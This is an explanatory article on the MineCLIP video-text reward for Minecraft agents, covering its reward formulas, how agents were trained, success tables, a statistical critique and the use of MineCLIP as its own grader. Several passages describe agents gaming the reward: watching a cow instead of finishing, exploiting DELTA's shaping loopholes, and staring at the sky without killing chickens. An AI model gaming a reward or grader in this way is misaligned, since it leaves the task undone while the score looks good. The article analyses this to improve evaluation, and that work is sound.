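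In the main experiments, Fan and colleagues used DIRECT for the animal and combat tasks and DELTA for the four creative tasks: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. Their published comparison covers only the animal tasks, so they give no figures for how much DELTA helped with targets that stay still. Someone still has to choose the formula for each group of tasks. This is less work than writing a distance reward, but it requires knowing in advance whether the target moves.

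### Watching the target or finishing the task

In a programmatic task, the agent also gets a success bonus for finishing. Whether the bonus makes finishing worthwhile depends on its size relative to the reward for watching.

Suppose the agent earns w at every step while the target is in view, and completing the task ends the episode. The left side of the following inequality is the agent's return if it watches for k steps and then collects a bonus B for completing the task. The right side is its return if it watches forever.

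$$\frac{w\,(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k B \;>\; \frac{w}{1-\gamma}$$

This simplifies to $B > w/(1-\gamma)$ for any k. At 0.45 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, watching earns a discounted total of up to 45, so a bonus of 200 is more than enough to make finishing the better choice. With a bonus of 1, the agent does better by waiting, because each step of delay loses at most 0.01 of the bonus and earns another 0.45. An agent that knew the time could watch until just before the time limit and then finish, but Fan and colleagues' agent does not receive the time as an input.

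It isn't clear how large the success bonus was in the MineCLIP runs. The 200-point bonus appears in the formulas for the hand-written rewards. For the MineCLIP runs, the paper describes the bonus only as a "binary reward", which taken literally means 1. The README of the code repository, MineDojo's *MineCLIP*, lists code for the hand-written rewards but none for combining MineCLIP's reward with the bonus.

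If the bonus was 1, the agent would have earned more by following a cow than by killing it, yet it killed the cow in 83.5% of test episodes. The bonus may have been larger, or the agent may have killed cows as a by-product of seeking reward. A clip in which the agent hits a cow probably matches "hunt a cow" better than one in which it walks behind the cow, and according to Jiang and Lu, two hits with a diamond sword can be enough to kill a cow.

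Jiang and colleagues do give their weights. They paid 100 for success, and multiplied the MineCLIP reward by a coefficient c before adding it. They tried three values of c on "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow", each with three versions of the video-text model. A coefficient of 0.1 worked best in five of the six combinations, so they used it in all their experiments. The table sets the different bonuses against the most that an agent could earn by watching at 0.45 a step, before multiplying by c:

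| Setting | Success bonus | Maximum value of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 200, as in the hand-written rewards | 200 | 45 |
| Bonus of 1 | 1 | 45 |
| Jiang and colleagues, c = 1 | 100 | 45 |
| Jiang and colleagues, c = 0.1 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, c = 0.01 | 100 | 0.45 |

The bonus is larger than the value of watching for all three of Jiang and colleagues' coefficients. A bonus of 100 is always enough at c = 1, since DIRECT gives less than 1 per step. But they still got better results with 0.1 than with 1, so it isn't enough for finishing to earn more in total than watching. The agent also has to discover the bonus, which it can do only by completing the task, whereas it can earn reward for watching from its first episodes. A large MineCLIP reward may have taught the agent to keep watching before it first completed the task, and a very small one may have given it too little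 guidance to complete it at all.

Creative tasks have no success bonus, and success doesn't end the episode. The agent therefore loses nothing by completing the task, but it has no extra reason to do so unless the match probability is higher when the task is complete than along the way.

### DELTA and potential-based shaping

If rewards are simply added up without discounting, DELTA's rewards telescope, which means that all the terms in the middle cancel:

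$$(P_1 - P_0) + (P_2 - P_1) + \dots + (P_T - P_{T-1}) = P_T - P_0$$

The sum of the rewards depends only on the first and last match probabilities. In the portal example it is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, however long the agent stands in front of the portal. Looking away and back again adds nothing, because the drop in probability cancels the rise.

A reward added to guide an agent towards another reward is known as a shaping reward, and *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes MineCLIP as a dense reward of this type. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add such a reward without changing which policy is best. They assign each state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent the following amount for moving from s to s′:

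$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The shaping rewards also telescope with discounting. The second term of each discounted reward cancels the first term of the one before, so the total over T steps is $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero once an episode has ended, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change its starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change how the policies rank.

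With the match probability as the potential, and the last 16 frames counted as part of the state, the formula gives $\gamma P_t - P_{t-1}$. DELTA leaves out the factor γ, and the difference is

$$P_t - P_{t-1} = \left(\gamma P_t - P_{t-1}\right) + (1-\gamma)\,P_t$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, DELTA thus equals potential-based shaping plus 1% of the DIRECT-Naive reward. Potential-based shaping subtracts 0.007 for each step the agent stands in front of the portal at P = 0.70, while DELTA subtracts nothing. Over unlimited time, these discounted subtractions would total about 0.70, so the incentive to stand there that remains under DELTA is small compared with the 45 points that DIRECT can give for watching.

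DELTA still leaves the agent something to exploit. Suppose P rises from 0.25 to 0.70 at one step and falls back 100 steps later. The agent gains 0.45 at once, while the later loss counts for only 37% as much, or 0.16. DELTA therefore gives a net reward of 0.29 for looking at the portal, even if this achieves nothing. Flicking the view back and forth is no better than keeping the portal in view, because each fall in P comes soon after the rise and cancels nearly all of the gain.

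An agent can also exploit the end of an episode. Under potential-based shaping the final potential is zero, so the potential the agent has built up is subtracted when the episode ends. DELTA does not subtract it. An agent that walks up to a cow, raises P to 0.70 and then ends the episode by killing the sheep next to it keeps the whole gain. The gain is less than 1, so a success bonus of 100 would far outweigh it, but a bonus of 1 would not outweigh it by much. DECKARD, a later Minecraft agent, uses another variant that gives a reward only when the score passes its highest value so far.

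Restoring the factor γ and penalizing the agent at the end of the episode would close both loopholes on programmatic tasks, but the agent still might not learn anything. Ng, Harada and Russell's result concerns which policy is best. PPO also needs a signal clear enough to find that policy, and DELTA's results on the animal tasks suggest that differences in P were too noisy or too small to provide one.

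The exact formula for potential-based shaping would not work on creative tasks, where MineCLIP is the only source of reward, because every policy would get the same return. An agent that walks to the portal and one that stares at the ground would both end up with −0.25, the negative of the match probability at the start. DELTA can teach the agent to find the portal only because it departs from the formula and lets the agent keep the reward it has gained.

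## Training agents on the reward, and what they learned

Fan and colleagues trained agents with MineCLIP's reward on twelve MineDojo tasks: four with farm animals, four against monsters and four creative ones. They trained one agent for each group, so the same network had to milk a cow or hunt a sheep depending on the sentence it received. The network is called MineAgent in MineDojo's code repository.

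### What the agent sees and does

At every step, MineAgent receives six inputs:

- the current picture, as 512 numbers from MineCLIP's image encoder
- the goal sentence, as 512 numbers from the text encoder
- the direction it is facing, as sines and cosines, so that 359° and 1° count as neighbours
- its coordinates in the world
- the types of block in the 3 × 3 × 3 space around it
- its previous action

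Small networks convert the last four inputs into vectors, and another layer merges everything into one vector of 512 numbers. One network uses this vector to compute a probability for each action. Another uses it to estimate the agent's expected return, which PPO uses to calculate advantages.

The agent has no memory beyond its previous action. MineCLIP's reward depends on the latest 16 frames, so the agent can get different rewards in situations that look the same to it. If a cow walks out of view, the agent has almost no information about where it went.

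The image encoder stays frozen during this training, so PPO cannot adapt the agent's vision to the task. But freezing it lets the policy and the reward share the stored frame vectors. If PPO changed the encoder, the policy would need its own copy. Fan and colleagues collected 100,000 steps of play for each round of PPO, and encoding them takes 100,000 passes through the image encoder instead of 1.6 million.

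The agent chooses one of 89 actions per step. Eighty-one of these turn the camera, combining one of nine horizontal angles with one of nine vertical angles, each from −60 to +60 degrees in steps of 15. The agent does nothing by choosing the camera action with both angles at zero. Another six actions move the agent (forward, forward with a jump, jump, back, left and right), and the last two are "use" and "attack". There are no crafting or inventory actions because none of the twelve tasks needs them.

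This set of actions makes early training difficult. An agent that chooses randomly among the 89 actions turns its view in 90% of steps, by 33 degrees horizontally on average. In 200 steps it moves forward four or five times and attacks about twice. Killing a cow takes at least two hits, so a random agent rarely succeeds even with a cow close by.

### Copying its own best episodes

PPO learns from the latest batch of play and then discards it. A rare success therefore affects the policy only briefly, and the agent may not repeat it for a long time. To learn more from such episodes, Fan and colleagues added self-imitation, in which the agent also trains on stored copies of its best attempts.

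*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and showed why it can help with exploration. One test used the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must pick up a key before opening a door. A standard agent often picked up the key by chance but did not learn to do so consistently, so it had few opportunities to discover what the key was for. With self-imitation, the agent quickly learned to fetch the key and went on to reach the door.

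Their version stores each past action $a$ in situation $s$ with the return $R$ that followed, and compares this return with the agent's current estimate $V(s)$. The loss for the policy is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\max(R - V(s),\ 0)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action. Minimizing this loss makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent would now expect. If it turned out worse, the loss is zero and the agent ignores it.

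MineAgent's version stores whole episodes. It keeps an episode if the agent succeeds, or if the return is far enough above the average of the episodes already stored. The threshold is two standard deviations above that average for animal and monster tasks, and half a standard deviation for creative tasks. For example, if the stored returns have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, an unsuccessful episode needs a return of at least 60 in an animal task or 45 in a creative one.

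After every 100,000 steps in the simulator, the agent makes ten passes over a selection of stored episodes and learns to make their actions more likely. The selection contains the same number of episodes from each task, so tasks with many successes are not overrepresented. Successful episodes are all equally likely to be selected, and unsuccessful ones have a smaller chance that depends on their return. Fan and colleagues report that this procedure, called self-imitation, dramatically improved the stability of training, the amount learned per step and the final success rate.

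Oh and colleagues also warn that copying past episodes can hurt if small, easy rewards distract the agent from a larger one. MineCLIP's reward for keeping an animal in view could have this effect. If the success bonus was only 1, a long episode spent watching a cow would have a higher return than a quick kill. The long episode could then easily pass the threshold and enter the store, although it would be less likely to be selected, which would limit the damage.

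### Smoothing the agent's movements

During training, the agent draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, which makes its play jittery. Besides making the footage look unlike YouTube videos and the reward less reliable, this hampers exploration, because some tasks require several attacks in a row. Fan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy. It compares the action probabilities at the current step, $\pi_t$, with those at the two steps before:

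$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t-1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t-2})\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if the policy gives "attack" and "forward" 50% each at one step, then 90% and 10% at the next, the divergence is about 0.37.

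The penalty depends on the policy's action probabilities rather than on the actions the agent samples. A policy that gives all 89 actions the same probability at every step has a penalty of zero, even though its camera jerks constantly. The penalty can therefore do little to reduce the random movements at the start of training. Later, it can discourage the agent from switching between strong preferences for different actions.

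The smoothing penalty may have contributed little. Its published weight is 0.0000001. The weight of PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to keep trying different actions, is at least 0.005, or at least 50,000 times as large. Fan and colleagues published learning curves with and without self-imitation, but did not publish the same comparison for the smoothing penalty.

### What the agents started with

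The agents began each episode close to their goal and with the right equipment. In the animal tasks, a cow, a sheep and a pig appeared nearby, and the agent already had the bucket, shears or diamond sword it needed. A similar set of hunting tasks in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sense of the distance, since the animals there spawn within 7 blocks. In MineCLIP's tasks, an agent that acted on the wrong animal failed.

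For the fights, the agent had a diamond sword, a shield and a full set of diamond armour. It started in the Nether to fight the zombie pigman and in the End, another separate part of the game world, to fight the enderman. It had an iron shovel for digging a hole and carpets for covering the floor of a house. In the eight programmatic tasks, it received the success bonus on top of MineCLIP's reward.

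Fan and colleagues trained on the animal and creative tasks in two stages with two tasks each, because their computers could not run enough simulators for four tasks at once. They kept the store of good episodes for the second stage but reset the part of the network that chooses actions, so that habits from the first two tasks would not stop the agent from exploring.

### Success rates on the twelve tasks

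Fan and colleagues compared the two variants of MineCLIP with three other rewards: the hand-written dense reward, the success bonus alone, and the original CLIP without training on Minecraft videos. All agents used the same network design and combination of PPO and self-imitation. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each, and ± shows the variation between runs.

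| Task | MineCLIP[attn] | MineCLIP[avg] | Hand-written | Bonus only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
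| Combat spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | – | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
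| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | – | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The figures for the last four tasks are less certain, because MineCLIP[attn] itself judged whether the agent had succeeded.

The two cow tasks provide the best evidence that the MineCLIP reward taught the agents something. With the success bonus alone, the agents almost never milked or killed a cow. With MineCLIP[attn] added, they milked it in 64.5% of episodes and killed it in 83.5%. The MineCLIP reward seems to have made less difference against spiders, where agents succeeded in 47.8% of episodes with the bonus alone. Hostile monsters come towards the player, so an agent can win some fights without having learned to find or chase anything.

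The monsters also vary in difficulty. *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same opponents and notes that a zombie has more health than a spider. An enderman has more health than either, and it does not attack until the player hits it or looks straight at it for long enough. The hand-written reward achieved only 0.3% on the enderman, so the zero there is not a failure specific to MineCLIP.

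The results for sheep are harder to explain. Hunting a sheep takes the same skills as hunting a cow, and agents trained with the hand-written reward had similar success at both, 41.9% for sheep and 48.3% for cows. With MineCLIP[attn], agents killed the cow ten times as often as the sheep. This suggests a problem with the reward for sheep, or with learning several tasks together, rather than sheep being harder to hunt. Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

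Agents given the original CLIP's scores as a dense reward did worse than agents given only the success bonus. They never killed a spider, while the agents with only the bonus did so in nearly half of the episodes. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's animals and monsters look too different from real ones. Training the reward model on YouTube videos was therefore essential for these tasks, and a poor dense reward can prevent an agent from learning a task it could learn without one.

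MineCLIP[avg], which ignores frame order, beat MineCLIP[attn] on four tasks: fighting a zombie, finding a portal, finding an ocean and, by a small margin, laying carpet. A still picture is enough to recognise a portal or an ocean, so frame order should matter little in finding them. MineCLIP[avg] was nearly useless on the animal tasks. Frame order may matter more for telling hunting from milking, but this doesn't explain why agents with MineCLIP[avg] fought zombies so well.

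Fan and colleagues write that their agent solves the majority of the twelve tasks, but they do not define a threshold for "solves". With MineCLIP[attn], its success rate is above 50% on five tasks. The number rises to eight only if the better variant is counted for each task.

### What the averages conceal

On some tasks, the three runs differ so much that their average doesn't describe any of them. For finding an ocean, MineCLIP[attn] averages 33.4 with a spread of 45.6. If the spread is the standard deviation of the three runs, calculated by dividing by three rather than two, one run must have succeeded about 98% of the time and the other two almost never. On the same assumption, two of the runs for milking a cow reached roughly 80 to 100%, and the third stayed below 15%. The runs with the hand-written reward for this task must have split in much the same way.

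In these cases, training either worked or failed, so the average mostly reflects how many of the three runs worked. One more success or failure could shift the average by 30 points. Testing each agent for 200 episodes makes each run's score more precise but doesn't reduce this variation between runs.

So few runs are common in the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) re-examined results on a set of Atari games and found that averages alone often led to different conclusions than a more thorough analysis. It recommends reporting intervals instead of single numbers. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, notes that highly cited work often uses one, three or five runs, and estimates that reliable confidence intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

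In later experiments, agents that Jiang and colleagues trained with the official MineCLIP reward mostly failed at hunting, as did those in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which is another reason for caution. MineDojo's repository lists no trained agents, and its spider combat demonstration runs a random policy, so other researchers have to train their own agents to check the results.

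### Comparing MineCLIP with hand-written rewards

Fan and colleagues describe MineCLIP as competitive with the hand-written rewards. They support this with a paired t-test on the differences between the two success rates on each task. For the eight programmatic tasks, the test gives p = 0.40, which means that if there were no real difference, an average gap at least this large would turn up about 40% of the time.

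The lack of a significant difference between the two rewards is not evidence that they are equally good. Lakens describes this inference as a common mistake in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). Halsey points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025) that a p-value can count against the assumption of no difference but never in its favour.

The differences themselves are more informative. In percentage points, MineCLIP[attn] minus the hand-written reward gives:

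| Task | Difference |
|---|---|
| Milk a cow | +1.7 |
| Hunt a cow | +35.2 |
| Shear a sheep | −40.2 |
| Hunt a sheep | −33.8 |
| Combat spider | −7.0 |
| Combat zombie | −2.5 |
| Combat zombie pigman | −12.0 |
| Combat enderman | −0.3 |

The average is −7.4 points, with a standard error of 8.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −27 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with either a clear disadvantage or a moderate advantage for MineCLIP. Without "hunt a cow", the average would fall to −13.4.

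Lakens recommends a different test for claims of this kind. The researcher first decides the largest difference that would count as unimportant, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5% error rate, this means checking whether the 90% interval, which is −23 to +8 points for these eight tasks, lies entirely within the chosen limits. If a difference of up to 10 points is unimportant, MineCLIP fails the test. It would pass only with limits of about 23 points on either side, and few people would consider success rates of 40% and 63% equivalent.

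All these calculations treat each average as exact and the eight tasks as a random sample. The real uncertainty is probably greater, given how much the training runs varied.

Fan and colleagues write that MineCLIP beat the hand-written rewards on three tasks, but that count seems to combine results from two variants. MineCLIP[attn] beat them on two tasks, milking a cow (by only 1.7 points) and hunting one. The third must be the zombie fight, where MineCLIP[avg] reached 72.3% and the hand-written reward 49.8%. Choosing the better variant after seeing the results gives MineCLIP two chances to beat the hand-written reward on each task.

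The improvement of up to 73% cited in the introduction's summary comes from "hunt a cow", where the success rate was 83.5% with MineCLIP and 48.3% with the hand-written reward. This gain of 35.2 percentage points is slightly less than the spread of 35.9 between the runs with the hand-written reward.

MineCLIP can be useful even when it does worse than hand-written rewards, because it takes much less work to apply to a new task. It did about as well or better on the two cow tasks and against spiders and zombies. On the two sheep tasks, the hand-written reward did enough better to justify the extra work.

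### One agent for all twelve tasks

Fan and colleagues also trained a single agent on all twelve tasks. To save computation, they didn't repeat the trial-and-error phase. The agent learned by imitating successful episodes collected during the earlier training. Its success rates, in percent, compare with those of the three group agents as follows:

| Task | Group agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
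| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 91.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 46.8 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 27.0 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| Combat zombie pigman | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Combat enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 | 99.3 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 | 95.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 | 85.8 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 | 96.5 |

The single agent did much better at shearing sheep and at finding portals and oceans, and much worse at hunting cows. The improvement is consistent with how it learned. Where one training run had worked and others had failed, it could copy plenty of episodes from the successful run and did not have to discover the behaviour by luck. The high rate for shearing also shows that the network can do the task, so the 12.1% in the main results comes from the difficulty of learning it with the MineCLIP reward.

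The paper reports a paired t-test for this comparison too, but its p-value of 0.372 comes from treating the two columns as unrelated sets of numbers. Pairing the tasks gives a p-value of about 0.18. The single agent is 13.6 points better on average, with a 95% interval from −7 to +35, so it is unclear whether combining the tasks helps overall.

### New surroundings and new tasks

To see how well the agents coped with unfamiliar scenes, Fan and colleagues tested them on four of the tasks with terrain, weather and lighting that had not occurred in training. For comparison, they used agents with the original CLIP image encoder. These are not the CLIP agents from the main table, which had failed all four tasks. They learned by imitation instead of from a CLIP reward, and so started from high success rates in familiar surroundings:

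| Task | MineCLIP, familiar | MineCLIP, new | CLIP, familiar | CLIP, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 64.8 | 90.0 | 29.2 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 16.7 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 | 62.1 | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 | 39.9 | 50.2 | 30.8 |

The MineCLIP agents lost less performance on every task. Fan and colleagues credit the YouTube videos, which show Minecraft in many kinds of landscape and light. That is plausible, but the two sets of agents differ in both training method and image encoder. An agent that has only copied successful episodes may have little practice at recovering when something looks different, whichever encoder it uses. Training both sets the same way would show how much the encoder contributes.

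Agents did not transfer their skills to new goals without further practice. When the goal was "hunt a pig", they succeeded in 1.3% of episodes, although they had learned to hunt cows and the two instructions differ by one word. Pigs had been in the field throughout the animal training, but acting on one had always counted as a failure, so the agents had an incentive to avoid them. Further training with the MineCLIP reward for the new goal raised the success rate to 46.0%. Performance on the other new task, collecting string from spiders, also improved considerably. Agents trained from scratch with the same amount of practice did worse on both tasks, so the earlier training evidently taught skills that helped once the agents could practise the new goals.

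## Using MineCLIP to judge whether a task was done

Fan and colleagues relied on MineCLIP's own verdicts for the success rates on the four creative tasks.

### From an average reward to a verdict

For each of these tasks, people labelled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run MineCLIP on each episode to get a reward for every step.
2. Average these rewards, which gives one score per episode.
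3. Split the 200 scores into two groups with K-means clustering. This algorithm assigns every score to the nearer of two group means, recalculates the means and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. Put the threshold midway between the two means. An episode with a higher score counts as a success.

Suppose six episodes have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The group means are 0.05 and 0.35, so the threshold is 0.20.

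K-means doesn't use the human labels, so it can't tune the threshold to match them. But it always produces two groups, even if all 200 episodes are failures, so the method works only if the episodes include a fair number of successes. Anyone who wants to grade a new task this way has to find some successful episodes first.

Fan and colleagues do not specify which reward formula they averaged, and the choice affects the score. With DELTA, the intermediate match probabilities cancel, so the average depends only on the first and last probabilities and the length of the episode. With DIRECT, the average depends on how long the target is in view. Suppose an agent earns 0.45 per step while it can see a portal, and an episode lasts 200 steps. An agent that spots the portal at step 150 and walks through it scores at most 0.11. An agent that has the portal in view for 190 steps but never goes near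 it fails the task, yet scores 0.43.

### Agreement with people on four simple tasks

The team measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of MineCLIP's successes that people also labelled as successes. Recall is the share of people's successes that MineCLIP found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

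Here TP is the number of real successes that MineCLIP accepts, FP is the number of failures it accepts, and FN is the number of real successes it rejects. If it accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 20 of the 100 failures, precision is 90/110 (82%), recall is 90/100 (90%), and F1 is 180/210 (86%). On a balanced set like this one, calling every episode a success would give an F1 of 67%, so a score below that is poor.

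| Task | MineCLIP[attn] | MineCLIP[avg] | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |

The lowest MineCLIP score, 97.4, means about five mistakes in 200 episodes. MineCLIP[avg] did at least as well as MineCLIP[attn] on every task, so frame order evidently isn't needed to recognise success here. Even training on Minecraft was almost unnecessary for the ocean task. Fan and colleagues suggest that oceans and holes in the game have similar textures to real ones.

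The ocean result also shows that a model can judge success well but still provide a poor reward for training. The original CLIP separated successes from failures almost perfectly, but agents trained on its reward found an ocean in only about 10% of episodes. Besides separating finished attempts from failed ones, a reward has to distinguish between the many unfinished situations along the way.

### Harder tasks, judged from YouTube videos

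For five more complex tasks, Fan and colleagues labelled 50 segments of YouTube video each and compared MineCLIP's verdicts with the labels, again using F1:

| Task | MineCLIP[attn] | MineCLIP[avg] | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

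These videos show human players and come from the same website as MineCLIP's training data, so they should suit the model better than jerky footage from an agent. The lower scores for farms and houses therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

A minecart is a distinctive object that stays in view throughout the ride, and a fence is made of blocks called fences. But Minecraft has no house block. Players build houses from wood, stone or almost anything else, and the result is a house because walls and a roof enclose a space. A player who stands close enough to place the next block may see only a few planks. Averaging over the whole video also makes houses harder to recognize, because a building video shows an unfinished house most of the time.

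It is hard to say how bad an F1 score of 63.7% is. The paper states that MineCLIP judged the videos "against a negative set", which could mean videos of other activities or a list of negative prompts. If a share p of the videos were real successes, calling every video a success would give an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds 63.7% once p is above 47%. On a balanced set, MineCLIP[attn] would therefore have scored slightly lower than that.

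The test may also have been easier than judging an agent's work. If the negative examples showed unrelated activities, MineCLIP only had to recognise that someone was building a house. The F1 scores don't measure whether it can tell if the house has a roof and a usable door. Fan and colleagues describe human judgement as an important alternative.

### The reward as its own grader

On the creative tasks, MineCLIP was the agents' only source of reward, and MineCLIP[attn] was then used to judge whether they had succeeded. An agent that learned to raise the match probability without doing the task would therefore have counted as successful. The comparison with agents trained on the original CLIP's reward also favours the MineCLIP agents, because the CLIP agents were not trained to raise the score used to judge success.

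Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to hunt chickens with the official MineCLIP reward. It kept looking at the sky, which they took as a sign that the sky earned a high reward. The game's own record of kills showed that the agent never killed a chicken in the test episodes. If MineCLIP had been used to measure success instead, the same agent might have had a high success rate.

People labelled 200 episodes and found that MineCLIP almost always judged them correctly. This is good evidence for similar episodes, but training changes which episodes occur. Suppose MineCLIP wrongly accepts 1% of ordinary failures. A sample of 100 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of these errors, so the check could easily miss them. One round of training collects 100,000 steps, or 500 episodes if each lasts 200 steps. If nearly all of them are failures, about five will wrongly get high scores. PPO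 and self-imitation can then make the actions in those episodes more likely, and after enough rounds the agent could usually fail in a way that MineCLIP accepts.

There is some evidence that agents weren't raising the score by a trick on every task. Agents trained with MineCLIP[attn] passed that model's test in little more than a third of portal and ocean episodes, and agents trained with MineCLIP[avg] did better on both. If the score had been easy to raise by a trick, the agents trained on it would probably have done better. But these low rates don't confirm the rates above 90% for digging a hole and laying carpet.

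People could check this directly by watching a random sample of the trained agents' episodes, without being told which reward each agent was trained with. At 20 steps a second, 100 episodes of 200 steps add up to less than 17 minutes of video. The simulator could also provide rough checks. An agent standing in a hole it has dug is lower than where it started and has blocks on all sides, and an agent that has laid carpet has fewer carpets in its inventory.

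### Digging a hole for another model's reward

Jiang and colleagues ran a partial check on "dig a hole" with CLIP4MC, their successor to MineCLIP. They trained one set of agents on CLIP4MC's reward and another on the official MineCLIP reward. All the agents started on a plain with an iron shovel and had 200 steps. The team then tested each agent for 100 episodes and used the official MineCLIP to calculate the average reward per step.

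The agents trained on the official reward scored highest, as expected, since the same model was used to score them. Those trained with CLIP4MC scored lower, but well above an agent that acted at random. The CLIP4MC agents' scores are better evidence that they were doing something like digging, because they had not trained on the official model's score and so had no chance to learn tricks that work only on that model.

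However, the two models have the same architecture and both start from CLIP's weights, and Jiang and colleagues used the official MineCLIP to select CLIP4MC's training clips. If the official model gives a high score to a close-up of bare earth, CLIP4MC may well do the same. The scoring also went in only one direction, since CLIP4MC did not score the agents trained on the official reward.

The test doesn't give a success rate either, because Fan and colleagues had not published their threshold for each task. Jiang and colleagues therefore plotted the success rate across a range of thresholds. At thresholds where agents trained on the official reward succeeded about 90% of the time, those trained with CLIP4MC did only slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues focused on those thresholds because the original paper reported a 91.6% success rate, but that rate was itself measured using MineCLIP, so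 it isn't independent evidence of where the threshold should be.

### Judges in later benchmarks

Several later benchmarks replace the matching score with a generative vision-language model, which takes pictures and written instructions and answers in words. In *Creative Agents*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4V to judge Minecraft buildings from screenshots. Four agents built from 20 instructions, such as one for a huge volcano made of ice, and GPT-4V chose the better of two buildings. It agreed with the majority of 49 people on 62.5% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. When GPT-4V rated buildings one at a time, its ratings ranked two agents in the same order as people's ratings in 67% of cases. Agreement on individual buildings was only modest, though Zhang and colleagues call the method reliable.

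*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark whose conference version appeared in 2025, provides a more thorough validation. Its judge is another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It then receives every thirtieth frame of the video, looks for evidence on each criterion and gives a grade from "very poor" to "excellent". MineCLIP produces a number without any explanation that a person could check.

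The researchers asked 20 experienced players to compare pairs of videos of the same task and kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner. These are the F1 scores for predicting the winner:

| Category | MineCLIP | GPT-4o with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Build | 45.0 | 85.0 |
| Craft | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Mine | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Explore | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

Random guessing would score about 50, so MineCLIP did worse than chance in four of the five categories. Scores as low as 0 and 11 may partly reflect how the researchers used its output to choose between two videos. The task is also harder than telling a success from a failure, because both videos may show the right animal or block and differ only in how well the player did. Still, building is the category closest to MineDojo's creative tasks, and GPT-4o led by 40 points there.

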